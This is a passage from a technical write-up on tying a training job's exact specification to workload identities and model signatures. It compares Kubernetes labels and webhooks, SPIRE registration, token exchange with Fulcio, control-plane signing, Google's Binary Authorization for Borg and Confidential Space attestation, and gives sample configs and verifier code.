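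The command drops all the template's metadata, which is safe only because Job A's author wrote no labels or annotations there. In other jobs, labels and annotations can affect the run. For example, SchedMD's *User Management in Slurm-bridge* describes annotations that determine which user and account a Kubernetes job is scheduled under in Slurm. An operator should list the labels and annotations that affect a run and include them in the hash. The operator should also publish the list and version the whole recipe, because a verifier who strips different fields will get a different digest.

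If a specification contains a secret, a verifier needs that secret to recalculate the digest, and replacing the secret changes the digest. Kubeflow's library, for instance, turns the optional settings for downloading a dataset, which can include an access token, into plain environment variables. The specification should instead name a Secret object that holds the token.

### References whose contents can change

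Like the path `/data/approved`, much of a job specification consists of references, whose contents can change while the digest stays the same.

| Reference | How the content changes | Fix | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tag | Somebody moves the tag to another image | Use the image's digest | A new approval for every rebuild, including security patches |
| ConfigMap (an object that holds settings) | Somebody edits or replaces it | Make it immutable and include a hash of its contents | A new object for every change of settings |
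| Code on a mounted volume | Somebody edits a file | Build the code into the image | A build after every edit |
| Packages installed at start | The package index offers a new version | Install them in the image, or list the hash of every package | A rebuild, or a lock file to maintain |
| Git branch | Somebody pushes a commit | Use the commit hash | A new specification for every commit |
| Dataset path | Somebody adds or replaces files | Use the digest of a dataset manifest | Time to hash the data, and a new manifest for each version |

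Kubeflow's examples contain several of these references. Its runtimes identify PyTorch images by tag. Some images in Kubeflow's *Job Template* have no tag, so Kubernetes uses whatever `latest` points to. A fine-tuning example takes its dataset from `hf://tatsu-lab/alpaca/data`, an address on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, without specifying a revision.

Packages that a job installs when it starts are a particular problem for long runs. In an example from Kubeflow's *PyTorch Guide*, every training node installs `transformers>=4.53.0`, which accepts any version from 4.53.0 on. If one of Job A's pods failed on day 20, its replacement could install a newer release than the other 63 workers had. Pinning each listed package to an exact version would help, but all of their dependencies need to be pinned too.

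In other cases the reference isn't visible in the specification. The training function in Kubeflow's *Getting Started* loads Fashion-MNIST, a small set of clothing images, through the torchvision library, which supplies the download address. The specification's digest covers the function's text, including the dataset's name, but not the address or the data. However, torchvision compares the download with checksums stored in its code. If the specification identifies the container image by digest, those checksums are fixed too, so the specification's digest indirectly fixes the data.

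Kubernetes rejects edits to an immutable ConfigMap, but a user can delete it and create another with the same name and different contents. A hash in the name or in an annotation helps only if something compares it with the contents when the job starts.

A dataset manifest lists each file with its digest, so the specification needs only the digest of the manifest. Job A could take a second argument, such as `--manifest=sha256:…`, and its code or a trusted loader would check the files against the manifest while reading them. Most of the work is hashing. Hashing a 10-terabyte dataset would take about 25 minutes at the rate that Sigstore reported for signing models and about 11 hours at the rate in *Sentry*, though many machines could share the work. Frozen manifests would also be inconvenient for some teams, such as those that add data during a run, because they would have to approve a new manifest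 for every addition.

Together these rules would slow down ordinary research, in which people edit a script and rerun it many times a day. Kubeflow's *Training Models* recommends Python functions for quick experiments and complete containers for production and reproducible builds. A lab could likewise require fixed references only for runs whose models it intends to sign. Researchers who want to keep editing code outside an image have few alternatives for now. The Kubeflow feature request *Snapshot users' workspace into distributed TrainJob workload* (2024) proposed copying a researcher's working files into each job, but it was still open when last listed.

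### Slurm submissions

On a Slurm cluster, the closest thing to a job specification is a batch script plus the options and environment variables that the user submits with it. An administrator can install a submission plugin that inspects every request. *Job Submit Plugin API*, published by Slurm's developer SchedMD, explains that Slurm's central controller calls the plugin with the user's values before filling in any defaults. The plugin can read the script, log it, change it or reject the job, so it could also calculate a digest. That digest would describe what the user sent, not what Slurm ran. Slurm can use several plugins, so one that records jobs should run after any that alter them.

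The environment needs more care than the script. By default, `sbatch` sends the user's whole shell environment, which can include values that change at every login. An operator who wants a stable digest should have users export only a named set of variables. The other two submission commands, `salloc` and `srun`, don't send the environment to the controller, so the plugin cannot record it for their jobs. Users can also modify a job after submitting it, and Slurm passes those changes to a separate function in the plugin, which would have to update the record. A Slurm script usually starts a program from a shared file system, so the script's digest doesn't cover the program's code, just as a Kubernetes Job's digest doesn't cover code on a mounted volume.

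### Changes to a running pod

A digest taken at creation can also go out of date, because Kubernetes allows some fields of an existing pod to change. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, an ordinary update can replace the image of any container, change the pod's time limits, add tolerations (which let it run on restricted nodes) and edit the gates that delay scheduling. Separate requests can resize a container's processor and memory allowance, add a temporary container for debugging, or assign the pod to a node. Nobody can edit the arguments, so Job A's pod cannot be given Job B's dataset argument this way. But somebody with permission to update the pod could swap the approved image for one that ignores the argument and reads `/data/other` instead. The pod would keep its name and UID, and the stored Job would keep its digest. The pod's generation counter goes up with each update to its specification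 but doesn't record what changed, so an investigator would need the cluster's audit log or a watcher that saved every version of the pod.

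## Ways to tie an identity to one job specification

By default, nothing that Kubernetes, SPIRE or Sigstore issues to a training job contains a digest of the job's specification. An operator who wants one has to add a trusted component that reads the stored Job and links it to the model's signature. The five designs below all distinguish Job A from Job B, but they differ in where they put the digest and who could forge it. For signing models, the most practical design is a signing service in the control plane that uses one stable name and puts the digest in the statement it signs. Putting the digest in the name works better when a service must decide access based on the name alone.

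### Looking up the pod's UID later

A projected token already contains the pod's UID, and a pod belongs to only one run. The cheapest design leaves the credentials as they are and relies on good records. For Job A it works like this:

1. A worker sends the model's digest and its projected token to a signing service inside the company.
2. The service checks the token through TokenReview and reads the pod's UID, `61a8f3c9-…`.
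3. It signs the model's digest and saves the UID with the signature.
4. Months later, an investigator looks up that pod in the cluster's records. Its owner is the Job with UID `9e27b4d1-…`, and the stored version of that Job contains `/data/approved`.

A model from Job B would lead the investigator to a different pod, a different Job and `/data/other`.

The signing service has to save the UID itself, because Fulcio leaves it out of the certificate. If the training code wrote it into the manifest instead, Job B's code could enter the UID of one of Job A's pods. Saving the whole token isn't enough, because the token doesn't identify the model, so anyone with a copy of Job A's token could attach it to a different file.

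The cluster may have deleted the pod and the Job by the time anyone investigates. The Kubernetes audit log can preserve both, but only if the cluster operator configures it to save the full response to each request that creates a Job or a pod. That response contains the object as stored, including any changes admission control made. At the lighter `Metadata` level, the log records who created `pretrain-run` and when, but not its arguments. Cloud providers usually don't let customers change the audit settings on hosted clusters, so those customers may need a separate program to save each object.

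The investigator has to trust the API server, the signing service and whoever keeps the records. Someone who can edit the log can make Job B look like Job A after the fact. A lab could make this harder by having an outside party timestamp a hash of the log every day. A user with permission to request tokens for `trainer` is a more immediate problem, because they can get a token bound to one of Job A's running pods and send it to the signing service with Job B's model.

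This design is reasonable for a company that wants to investigate its own models, but an outside verifier needs access to the company's logs and has to repeat the lookup for every model.

### Putting the digest in the SPIFFE ID

On Kubernetes, operators rarely write SPIRE registration entries by hand, because SPIRE's controller creates, updates and deletes them as pods come and go. Red Hat's *Zero Trust Workload Identity Manager* describes a supported version for the company's OpenShift platform. The controller builds each SPIFFE ID from a template. The default template, given in SPIFFE's *Identifiers*, takes the namespace from the pod's metadata. That metadata also includes the pod's labels, so if a label contains the digest of the job specification, a custom template can include that digest in the SPIFFE ID.

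For Job A, the digest passes through five steps:

1. The user submits the Job. A mutating webhook calculates the digest and writes it as a label in the pod template, replacing any value the user put there.
2. After all the other changes, a validating webhook calculates the digest again and rejects the Job if the label doesn't match.
3. The Job controller copies the label from the template to each of the 64 pods.
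4. SPIRE's controller registers each pod under its UID and puts the digest in the SPIFFE ID.
5. A worker requests a JWT-SVID for the audience `sigstore`, and Fulcio copies the SPIFFE ID into the certificate.

The design needs both webhooks because only a mutating webhook can write the label, and another mutating webhook may change the Job afterwards. The digest calculation must leave out the label itself, or adding the label would change the digest. A Kubernetes label can hold at most 63 characters, but a SHA-256 digest in hexadecimal has 64, so the webhook can write the full digest in base32, which takes 52.

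This resource tells SPIRE's controller how to name the pods:

```yaml
apiVersion: spire.spiffe.io/v1alpha1
kind: ClusterSPIFFEID
metadata:
  name: training-runs
spec:
  spiffeIDTemplate: 'spiffe://{{ .TrustDomain }}/ns/{{ .PodMeta.Namespace }}/spec/{{ index .PodMeta.Labels "example.com/spec-digest" }}'
  namespaceSelector:
    matchLabels:
      kubernetes.io/metadata.name: pretrain
  podSelector:
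    matchExpressions:
    - key: example.com/spec-digest
      operator: Exists
```

The two jobs then receive different names:

```
Job A: spiffe://example.com/ns/pretrain/spec/k3vd5n...
Job B: spiffe://example.com/ns/pretrain/spec/w6qat2...
```

Unless the operator changes the default settings, the pods also receive the usual ID, which contains the namespace and service account. SPIFFE notes that some programs work reliably only with one SVID at a time, and shows how to exclude a namespace from the default. Without that exclusion, the signing program might use the service account's ID, and the certificate would then lack the digest.

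This design is secure only if users can't freely choose the label's value. *SVID Issuance Policy*, from Defakto (formerly SPIRL), explains why its product doesn't let operators select a policy by pod label or annotation. The workload's author supplies the labels, so the product accepts only properties that the platform sets, such as the namespace. The same objection applies here unless admission control stops the author from choosing the label. Job B's author could skip the Job object and create a pod directly, with Job A's digest as its label. The operator therefore needs another rule that accepts the label only on pods created by the Job controller, which has its own service account, and rejects later changes to the label. The checks on Jobs must also cover updates, since Kubernetes lets users edit the template's labels while a Job is suspended.

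A webhook can also fail open. If the operator has configured Kubernetes to admit Jobs when the webhooks don't respond, Job B's author can wait for an outage and write the label by hand. Setting the failure policy to `Fail` prevents this, but also blocks all new training jobs during the outage.

Besides the webhooks, a verifier has to trust the SPIRE server, its controller and everyone who can edit `ClusterSPIFFEID` resources. Any of those editors could add a resource with Job A's digest hardcoded in its template, which would give Job A's SPIFFE ID to every pod the resource selected. Kuma, a separate system that manages traffic between services, can also build SPIFFE IDs from labels, and those labels would need the same protection.

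### Creating a registration entry for each run

The digest doesn't have to travel in a label if the software that runs the job registers its identity directly. Tekton has a proposal for this called TEP-0089. Tekton calls one execution of a task a TaskRun, and each TaskRun runs in its own pod. Tekton describes these steps:

1. Tekton's controller creates the pod for the TaskRun.
2. When the pod is ready, the controller registers an identity for it with the SPIRE server, along with the properties that SPIRE should check.
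3. After the task's steps finish, a Tekton program in the pod, the entrypointer, requests an SVID.
4. The SPIRE agent inspects the pod, and the entrypointer receives a certificate and private key.
5. The entrypointer signs the TaskRun's results, which are short values such as the digest of a finished image, and saves the signature and certificate with them.

Tekton's documentation still marks SPIRE support as "not yet functional". The project has finished the first of four phases, a client that connects to SPIRE, and is working on the configuration for it. The remaining phases would add signing and have Tekton Chains, a separate component that writes provenance statements, check the signatures. The published setup would also fail as written. It gives the nodes the ID `spiffe://example.org/allnodes` but names `spiffe://example.org/allnode` as the parent of the controller's entry, so no agent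 could issue the controller's identity.

A controller for training jobs could follow the same plan. For Job A, it would read the stored Job, calculate the digest and create an entry like this for each pod:

```
spire-server entry create \
  -spiffeID spiffe://example.com/ns/pretrain/spec/k3vd5n... \
  -parentID spiffe://example.com/gpu-nodes \
  -selector k8s:pod-uid:61a8f3c9-... \
  -selector k8s:container-image:registry.example/trainer@sha256:4c1f...
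```

Job B's pods would get entries containing Job B's digest. When a pod failed, the controller would delete its entry and create one for the replacement. A short delay before registration wouldn't affect a job that signs only at the end of a 30-day run, but a job that needed its identity at the start would have to retry until it was registered.

Before registering a pod, the controller should compare the pod's image, command, arguments, environment and volumes with Job A's template. A user can still create a pod directly and name Job A as its owner, but gains little because the pod must run what Job A would have run. The comparison has to allow for changes that admission control makes to every pod, such as the added token volume.

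The controller needs broad permissions. Tekton's setup gives its controller an `admin` identity on the SPIRE server so that it can create entries while the cluster is running. An attacker who took over such a controller could register Job B's pods under Job A's name, or claim another team's identity in the same trust domain. A lab could limit the damage by giving training jobs a separate trust domain and SPIRE server.

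SPIRE's developers are exploring another way to do the comparison. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a scheme in which one attestor, the plugin that inspects a process, passes its verified results to the next. Red Hat wants to use it for AI agents. SPIRE's Kubernetes attestor would check the pod and its image signature, and a second attestor would then check the agent's description of itself. In a training cluster, the second attestor could use the verified pod UID to fetch the stored Job and produce a selector containing the Job's digest. This would give SPIRE a selector for the dataset argument, which it currently lacks, and the operator could write Job A's entry before submission because the digest is known in advance. The scheme is still under discussion and has not been released.

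### Exchanging the pod's token

An operator can leave SPIRE out and run a token service that adds the digest. Job A's signing program would start with a projected token made out to the token service:

1. The program sends the token to the service.
2. The service checks it through TokenReview and reads the pod's UID.
3. The service fetches the pod and its owning Job from the API server, and checks that the pod matches the Job's template.
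4. It calculates the Job's digest and issues a new token for the audience `sigstore`.
5. The program sends the new token to a private Fulcio, which copies the digest into the certificate.

The new token might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.example.com",
  "sub": "pretrain/trainer",
  "aud": "sigstore",
  "iat": 1793145600,
  "exp": 1793145900,
  "namespace": "pretrain",
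  "service_account": "trainer",
  "job_uid": "9e27b4d1-...",
  "spec_digest": "sha256:56ea3eb..."
}
```

Job B's token would have the same subject but a different `job_uid` and `spec_digest`.

Fulcio's built-in settings for Kubernetes and SPIFFE tokens would throw the digest away. Its settings for CI systems are more flexible. Sigstore's *Fulcio Streamlines Onboarding for CI Identity Providers* explains that adding a CI system used to require new code and a new release of Fulcio, and now takes only a configuration file. The file contains a template for each certificate field, and an operator can use it for a token service as well:

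```yaml
oidc-issuers:
  https://tokens.example.com:
    issuer-url: https://tokens.example.com
    client-id: sigstore
    type: ci-provider
    ci-provider: training-jobs
ci-issuer-metadata:
  training-jobs:
    default-template-values:
      url: "https://tokens.example.com"
    extension-templates:
      build-config-digest: "spec_digest"
      run-invocation-uri: "{{ .url }}/jobs/{{ .job_uid }}"
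    subject-alternative-name-template: "{{ .url }}/ns/{{ .namespace }}/sa/{{ .service_account }}"
```

Each field takes either a bare claim name, as with `spec_digest`, or a string with claims inside double braces. Sigstore defines Build Config Digest as an unchangeable reference to the version of the instructions that started the build. A digest of the job specification fits that definition well. GitLab fills the same field with the commit hash of the CI configuration file in its guide to running a private Fulcio. Run Invocation URI is meant to identify one execution, so the Job's UID belongs there.

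If a token lacks a claim that a template uses, Fulcio looks for a default with the same name. An operator who set Job A's digest as the default for `spec_digest` would give that digest to every job whose token lacked the claim. With no default, Sigstore's code returns an error, which is safer. A claim in the token also overrides a default of the same name, so the token service must never let a user add a claim called `url`.

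The token service becomes a small certificate authority, so anyone who steals its signing key can obtain a certificate with any digest. It also inherits the weaknesses of the projected token. Anyone who obtains a token bound to Job A's pod can exchange it for one with Job A's digest.

A lab that already uses SPIRE may not need a separate service. A SPIRE server plugin can change the claims in a JWT-SVID but, according to pkg.go.dev, not its SPIFFE ID. The server gives this plugin the SPIFFE ID and the proposed claims, but not the UID of the pod requesting the token. If both jobs share the ID for `trainer`, the plugin can't determine which digest to add. Each run would need its own ID, perhaps one containing the Job's UID, which the plugin could use to find the stored specification. The operator would also have to register SPIRE with Fulcio as a CI provider, because Fulcio's SPIFFE setting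 copies only the ID.

Defakto's *JWT-SVID Customization* describes a commercial version that requires less work from the operator. A template adds claims to each token, and every value must come from a property that the software has discovered about the workload, so operators can't enter Job A's digest as a constant. If the discovered property is a label or an annotation, the operator again has to stop users from setting it.

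This design normally requires a private Sigstore instance. The public instance doesn't accept tokens even from self-hosted GitLab servers, and a lab's token service would be a more unusual case. For the public instance to accept its tokens, the service would have to meet Sigstore's requirements for CI systems, which include a token claim for the type of machine.

Private Rekor and Fulcio servers need careful setup if people are going to check signatures years later. GitLab warns that Rekor by default creates a new signing key and an empty log every time it starts, so a model signed before a restart would fail verification against the new key. The operator has to give Rekor a permanent key and log before signing anything that matters. Fulcio also needs a certificate log, because without one it issues certificates that Cosign can't verify, and the signer sees no error at the time.

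### Signing from the control plane

In the remaining design, the training job doesn't sign anything under its own name. A signing service run by the platform reads the stored Job and signs a provenance statement about it. For Job A:

1. The signer sees the new Job, reads its stored specification and calculates the digest.
2. The training code saves the finished model in an agreed place.
3. The signer hashes the model and confirms that the Job completed.
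4. It writes a statement that links the model's digest to the specification and the Job's UID.
5. It signs the statement under its own name, which is the same for every job.

The statement could follow SLSA's format:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "model-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "a81f..."}}
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {
        "specDigest": "sha256:56ea3eb...",
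        "spec": { "parallelism": 64, "...": "..." }
      }
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "metadata": {"invocationId": "9e27b4d1-..."}
    }
  }
}
```

For Job B, the signer would write `sha256:b7a009e...` and include the specification with `/data/other`. The certificate's name would be the same for both jobs. The signature shows only which service wrote the statement, so the verifier has to read the statement to tell the jobs apart.

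This design can use the public Sigstore without any custom claims. If the signer runs on an Amazon or Google cluster under the service account `training-signer` in the `platform` namespace, Fulcio will issue an ordinary certificate for that account. The certificate names only the account, but that matters much less here because the account runs only one program. The operator has to keep everyone else from creating pods in `platform`, because anyone who can create one there can sign as the service.

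Tekton Chains already works this way for software builds. It runs as its own controller, watches TaskRuns and signs provenance for them. In Tekton's *Getting Started Supply Chain Security*, the user stores the Chains signing key in the `tekton-chains` namespace, away from the build pods. But Chains takes the output digest from results that the task reports, so the task's author has some control over that part of the provenance.

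Chains is more useful as a model for a training signer than as a ready-made one, because a TaskRun has only one pod and Job A has 64. A lab could use a TaskRun to submit Job A and wait for it, but the statement would then describe the submitting task rather than the job itself. Tekton's *SLSA Provenance* mentions a similar problem with pipelines, where a statement about one task leaves out the details of the others. A training signer should produce statements that cover the whole Job or JobSet.

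The signer can attach a correct job specification to the wrong model. If Job A saves its model on a shared volume and Job B can write there, Job B can replace the file before the signer hashes it. The signed statement would then attach Job A's parameters to Job B's output, which is the forgery that SLSA warns about. The operator has to make sure that only Job A can write to the place where the signer collects Job A's model. The verifier also has to trust the signer's code and its administrators, who could sign a false statement about any run.

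#### Requesting an identity for the Job itself

The signer might also need a credential that belongs to Job A, for example to sign as that run or to fetch files that only Job A may read. SPIFFE has a draft standard for this, the Broker API. A broker is trusted infrastructure that acts on behalf of workloads. The usual example is a service mesh, which handles network connections for applications. The broker sends a workload reference to SPIRE or another SPIFFE implementation and receives that workload's SVIDs.

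SPIFFE defines two kinds of reference. One is a process ID, which works only on the same machine. The other can point to any Kubernetes object, including custom objects such as a JobSet or TrainJob. The signer could refer to Job A like this:

```
KubernetesObjectReference {
  type: { plural: "jobs", group: "batch" }
  key: { namespace: "pretrain", name: "pretrain-run" }
  uid: "9e27b4d1-..."
}
```

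Either the Job's name or its UID would be enough, but it is better to send both because the server must then check that they still belong to the same object. If somebody had deleted Job A and submitted Job B under the same name, the request would fail. The credential also covers the whole run, so it doesn't matter which of the 64 pods finished the model or how many failed.

The standard doesn't specify how an implementation turns an object into a SPIFFE ID. One implementation could build the ID from the Job's namespace and service account, which would give Job A and Job B the same ID. Another could use the Job's UID or a digest of its specification. The server must confirm that the object exists, but the standard doesn't require it to read the dataset argument. An operator who wants the digest in the ID still has to implement that.

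A broker is powerful because it receives private keys for other workloads. SPIFFE requires the broker and the server to authenticate each other with certificates, and recommends a fixed list of permitted brokers. An implementation may also restrict a broker to particular kinds of object or namespaces. In this cluster, the operator could limit the signer to Jobs in `pretrain`. The server can accept connections from brokers over a network, so a signer could run outside the training cluster, where the cluster's users are less likely to reach it.

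Once Kubernetes deletes the Job, the server must stop supplying SVIDs for it and the broker must discard those it has. The signer therefore has to finish before any automatic clean-up removes the Job. SPIFFE classes the standard as "Incubating", so its details may still change.

### What the verifier checks

In all of these policies, the verifier calculates the expected digest from Job A's approved specification. The examples use the checks that Sigstore's *Policy* documents for its Python library. The verifier also has to check that the model's files match the signed manifest.

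When the digest is in the SPIFFE ID, the policy is one exact name and its issuer:

```python
policy = Identity(
    identity="spiffe://example.com/ns/pretrain/spec/k3vd5n...",
    issuer="https://spire.example.com",
)
```

Job B's certificate has a different name, so the library rejects it. The same policy works when a controller creates an entry for each run.

With the token service, the name is stable and the digest is in a separate field. The verifier has to require both:

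```python
policy = AllOf([
    Identity(
        identity="https://tokens.example.com/ns/pretrain/sa/trainer",
        issuer="https://tokens.example.com",
    ),
    OIDCBuildConfigDigest("sha256:56ea3eb..."),
])
```

The second check is easy to forget. For example, the Cosign command in GitLab's guide checks only the name and the issuer, so someone who copied it for this design would accept a model from Job B.

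With a control-plane signer, the library checks who signed the statement, and the verifier's own code checks what is in it:

```python
policy = Identity(
    identity="https://kubernetes.io/namespaces/platform/serviceaccounts/training-signer",
    issuer="https://cluster.example.com",
)
_, payload = verifier.verify_dsse(bundle, policy)
statement = json.loads(payload)
params = statement["predicate"]["buildDefinition"]["externalParameters"]

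accepted = (
    statement["subject"][0]["digest"]["sha256"] == model_digest
    and params["specDigest"] == "sha256:56ea3eb..."
)
```

If this code didn't compare `specDigest`, it would accept a true statement about Job B. Comparing the subject stops it from accepting Job A's statement alongside a model that Job A didn't produce. A complete version would also check the statement's type, so that it doesn't treat another kind of document as provenance.

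The library treats the issuer as optional in `Identity`, but a verifier should always supply it. A lab with many approved jobs can list the approved digests in one policy using `AnyOf`, which accepts a certificate that passes at least one of several checks.

A verifier also needs a rule for models without a signature. Red Hat's Kubernetes operator for AI agents doesn't block an agent description that lacks a signature bundle, even when enforcement is on, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. That is sensible during a migration, but if a model verifier kept the same rule permanently, Job B's author could avoid every check by deleting the signature.

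### A digest in the name or in the statement

The main advantage of putting the digest in the name is that ordinary software already checks names. Cosign, cloud identity services and SPIFFE-aware servers can all compare an expected name with the one in a credential, without support for job specifications. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend that issuers make workloads distinguishable by subject alone, so that policies don't depend on one vendor's claims. A check on a custom claim is also easier to leave out, as GitLab's command shows.

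However, giving every specification a new name makes policies harder to maintain. It also goes against Sigstore's advice on stable names, and somebody would probably write a pattern that accepts everything under `/spec/`, including Job B. If the operator changed how the digest is computed, every job would get a new name even if its specification hadn't changed. The public Sigstore would also publish every digest.

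A statement can hold much more than a digest. If it includes the specification, the verifier can see that the dataset argument is `/data/other`, whereas a mismatched name shows only that something differs. The signer can add the digest of a dataset manifest or correct the format later without changing its own name, and the lab can send the statement only to the people who need it. However, each verifier needs software that reads the statement and compares it with an approved specification, because the signature alone shows only that the lab's signer handled the model.

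For a finished model, the statement is usually a better place than the name. Verification happens long after training, when a person or program has time to read the document, and the list of relevant facts will probably grow. Names suit decisions made during the run. For example, a storage service has to decide within milliseconds whether to accept a write, and it normally has only the caller's identity. A lab could use both by having the storage service let only the SPIFFE ID with Job A's digest write to Job A's output directory, and then having the control-plane signer hash the model there and sign the statement. Job B would have to compromise a node or the storage service to put its model in that directory.

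The table compares the five designs. All of them also depend on the Kubernetes API server and on the nodes where the job runs.

| Design | Who else the verifier must trust | Existing support | Works with public Sigstore? | Work for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the pod's UID | The signing service and whoever keeps the cluster's records | Tokens contain the UID, but the lab has to build the signing service and keep full records | Only with a separate record of the UID, which the certificate omits | An investigation for each model |
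| Digest in the SPIFFE ID | The webhooks, SPIRE and anyone who can edit its naming templates | SPIRE's controller supports templates, but the lab has to write the webhooks | Only if Sigstore adds the lab's trust domain | One new name for each approved specification |
| Registration entry for each run | SPIRE and a controller that can create entries | Tekton's version is not functional, and a training version would need a new controller | Only if Sigstore adds the lab's trust domain | One new name for each approved specification |
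| Token exchange | The token service and the private Fulcio | Fulcio supports the certificate field, but the lab has to write the token service | Only if Sigstore adds the token service as an issuer | One stable name and a list of approved digests |
| Control-plane signer | The signer, its administrators and the storage for finished models | Tekton Chains does this for builds, but not for training runs with many pods | Yes, on a cluster whose issuer Sigstore accepts | One stable name and software that checks the statement |

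## Identities derived from measured software and launch settings

A platform can withhold a job's credential until it has checked the job's code and settings. Google does this in its own data centres. Some processors can also sign a report of the software a virtual machine started, so a verifier no longer has to trust the node's administrator. Either approach can distinguish Job A from Job B if the check covers the dataset argument, but some published examples check only the image. The files in the dataset need separate protection.

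### Binary Authorization for Borg

Borg is Google's internal counterpart to Kubernetes. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes BAB, a check that limits what an employee acting alone can run in production. Google (2019) published the first account of BAB, and SLSA later adopted some of its ideas.

Every Borg job runs under a service identity, and several jobs can share one, as with a Kubernetes service account. The team that owns the identity writes a policy for it, and any change to the policy needs a code review. By default, the policy requires that:

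- a signed record from the build system traces the container image to its source code;
- the source code came from a specified place in the company's repository, which generally means that another engineer reviewed it;
- the job's configuration, including its flags and arguments, went through the same review.

When somebody submits a job, Borg's central controller uses BAB to check it against the policy. The controller is also the certificate authority for Google's internal services. If the job passes, the controller issues the job a certificate and starts it. Otherwise the job doesn't start, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy jobs under the job's identity.

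On Borg, Job B's author couldn't replace `/data/approved` with `/data/other` without a review. But the certificate names only the service, so if a reviewer had approved Job B's configuration for another purpose, both jobs could run as `trainer` and sign under the same name. To separate them, the team would have to give Job A its own identity, with a policy that admits only Job A's configuration.

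Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but they have to give a reason. BAB logs the job and alerts the central security team and the identity's owners. BAB also rechecks jobs at least once a day after they start, partly to find those deployed through an override. A failed recheck alerts the owners but doesn't stop the job. Job B could therefore run under an override and sign a model before anyone acted, and a verifier who saw only the certificate wouldn't know about the override.

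Google doesn't apply the full process to all machine-learning work. It finds that human review before every deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, and it uses other controls for that work but doesn't name them. A final training run is probably a better candidate for the full process, because its configuration needs only one review for 30 days of computing.

A lab could introduce a similar check gradually, first logging the jobs that would fail and later blocking them. Google Cloud began this way with Binary Authorization, a related product for its customers, but its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. It now typically enforces the policy from the start of a new project.

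### Reports signed by the processor

BAB depends on Google's controllers and machines, and SPIRE's agent relies on the node's kernel and kubelet for its information. A verifier who doesn't trust the platform's administrators needs evidence that those administrators can't produce themselves, and a confidential virtual machine (VM) can provide some. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and isolates it from the physical host's software and administrators. The main implementations are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

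Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* explains how this works in Contrast, the company's software for running Kubernetes pods in confidential VMs:

1. As the VM starts, the processor hashes its initial memory, which includes the kernel and the kernel's startup options. This hash is the launch measurement.
2. The processor puts the measurement in a report, along with its firmware versions. One field of the report holds a value that the host set at launch. Another holds a value from inside the VM, such as a hash of the VM's public key and a nonce (a random number that shows the report is fresh).
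3. The processor's firmware signs the report, and anyone can check the signature with public keys from Intel or AMD.
4. An attestation service compares the report with the expected values. If they match, it releases a token, a certificate or a key.

The public key in the report ties the credential to that VM, so another machine can't use a copy of the report. But the launch measurement covers only the software that the VM boots. The dataset argument arrives later, when a container starts, so the evidence has to include it some other way.

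### Confidential Space

Google's Confidential Space runs a single container in a confidential VM, on an operating system with remote login removed. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* treats the person who runs the VM as a possible attacker. To use Confidential Space for Job A, a lab would have to start each worker as a Confidential Space VM instead of as a Kubernetes pod.

The system records what it starts in a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that SPIRE can use to identify a machine. The TPM's registers can't be set directly. Software can only extend them, which combines the old value with a new measurement *m* and hashes the result:

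> new value = H(old value ‖ *m*)

The boot software extends a TPM register with a measurement of each component before running it. The launcher program then downloads the container image and adds measurements of the container and its configuration, including the arguments. The TPM signs the final register values. Google's attestation service receives the signed values and a log of the individual measurements, recalculates the values from the log, and issues an OpenID Connect token if the two sets of values match.

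Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists what the token contains. With some claims left out, Job A's first worker might receive:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://confidentialcomputing.googleapis.com",
  "sub": "https://www.googleapis.com/compute/v1/projects/lab/zones/us-central1-a/instances/pretrain-0",
  "aud": "model-signing",
  "eat_nonce": "a81f...",
  "hwmodel": "GCP_INTEL_TDX",
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
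  "submods": {
    "container": {
      "image_digest": "sha256:4c1f...",
      "args": ["/app/train", "--dataset=/data/approved"],
      "cmd_override": ["--dataset=/data/approved"]
    }
  }
}
```

Job B's token would have `/data/other` in `args` and `cmd_override`. The `args` claim holds the full command line, and an `env` claim holds the environment variables. No Kubernetes token or SVID described so far contains the command line or environment variables without custom software. But the token's subject is only the VM's address, so a service that checks only the subject can't determine what the VM ran.

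A resource owner can write a policy over these claims. Using the expressions in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, a policy for Job A would be:

```
"STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes &&
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:4c1f..." &&
assertion.submods.container.cmd_override == ["--dataset=/data/approved"] &&
size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0
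```

The last line rejects any environment variable that the person running the VM has changed. The policy could compare the whole `env` claim instead, but Google's sample token includes the host name in that claim, so an exact match might fail on another worker.

The image's author can also fix the dataset path. According to Google Cloud's *Launch policies*, an operator can override the image's default arguments only if the author has added a label that allows it, and can set only the environment variables that the author lists. If the author builds `/data/approved` into the image without that label, Job B needs a different image, which will have a different digest. Ordinary Kubernetes doesn't restrict arguments or environment variables in this way.

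#### Mistakes in the policy

The `STABLE` check is easy to leave out, but it denies access to workloads running on Google's debug version of the operating system, which has weaker protections. In a review of Confidential Space, the security company NCC Group (2025) warned that a policy on Amazon's cloud without this check could let those workloads use Amazon resources.

Tokens formatted for Amazon's access policies also carry fewer usable details. The tags that Amazon can check include the image digest, the project and the zone, but not the arguments or environment. If the image allows argument overrides, such a policy could not distinguish Job A from Job B. To separate them, the lab would have to build the path into the image.

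Google labels its newest operating system image `LATEST` for about a month and `STABLE` for about six. If a policy required `LATEST`, Job A's image could lose that label during the 30-day run, and the job would fail the check when the launcher next refreshed its token. Google recommends `STABLE` instead.

#### Linking the token to a model

The program in the container can request a token with an audience it chooses and up to six nonces. A nonce normally shows that a token is fresh, but the program could also use the finished model's digest as a nonce. The resulting token would link that digest to the image and arguments that the VM started with.

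Google Cloud's documentation lists the allowed nonce length as 10 to 74 bytes on one page and 8 to 88 on another. A SHA-256 digest in hexadecimal fits both ranges. Google's sample token lasts an hour, so the lab would also need a trusted timestamp, as it would with a Sigstore certificate. The program can request a token that includes its certificate chain, which a verifier can later check against a saved root certificate.

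The training code chooses the nonce, so it could submit the digest of a model it didn't train. The token is good evidence about the model only if the code in the approved image hashes the right file.

### Confidential containers on Kubernetes

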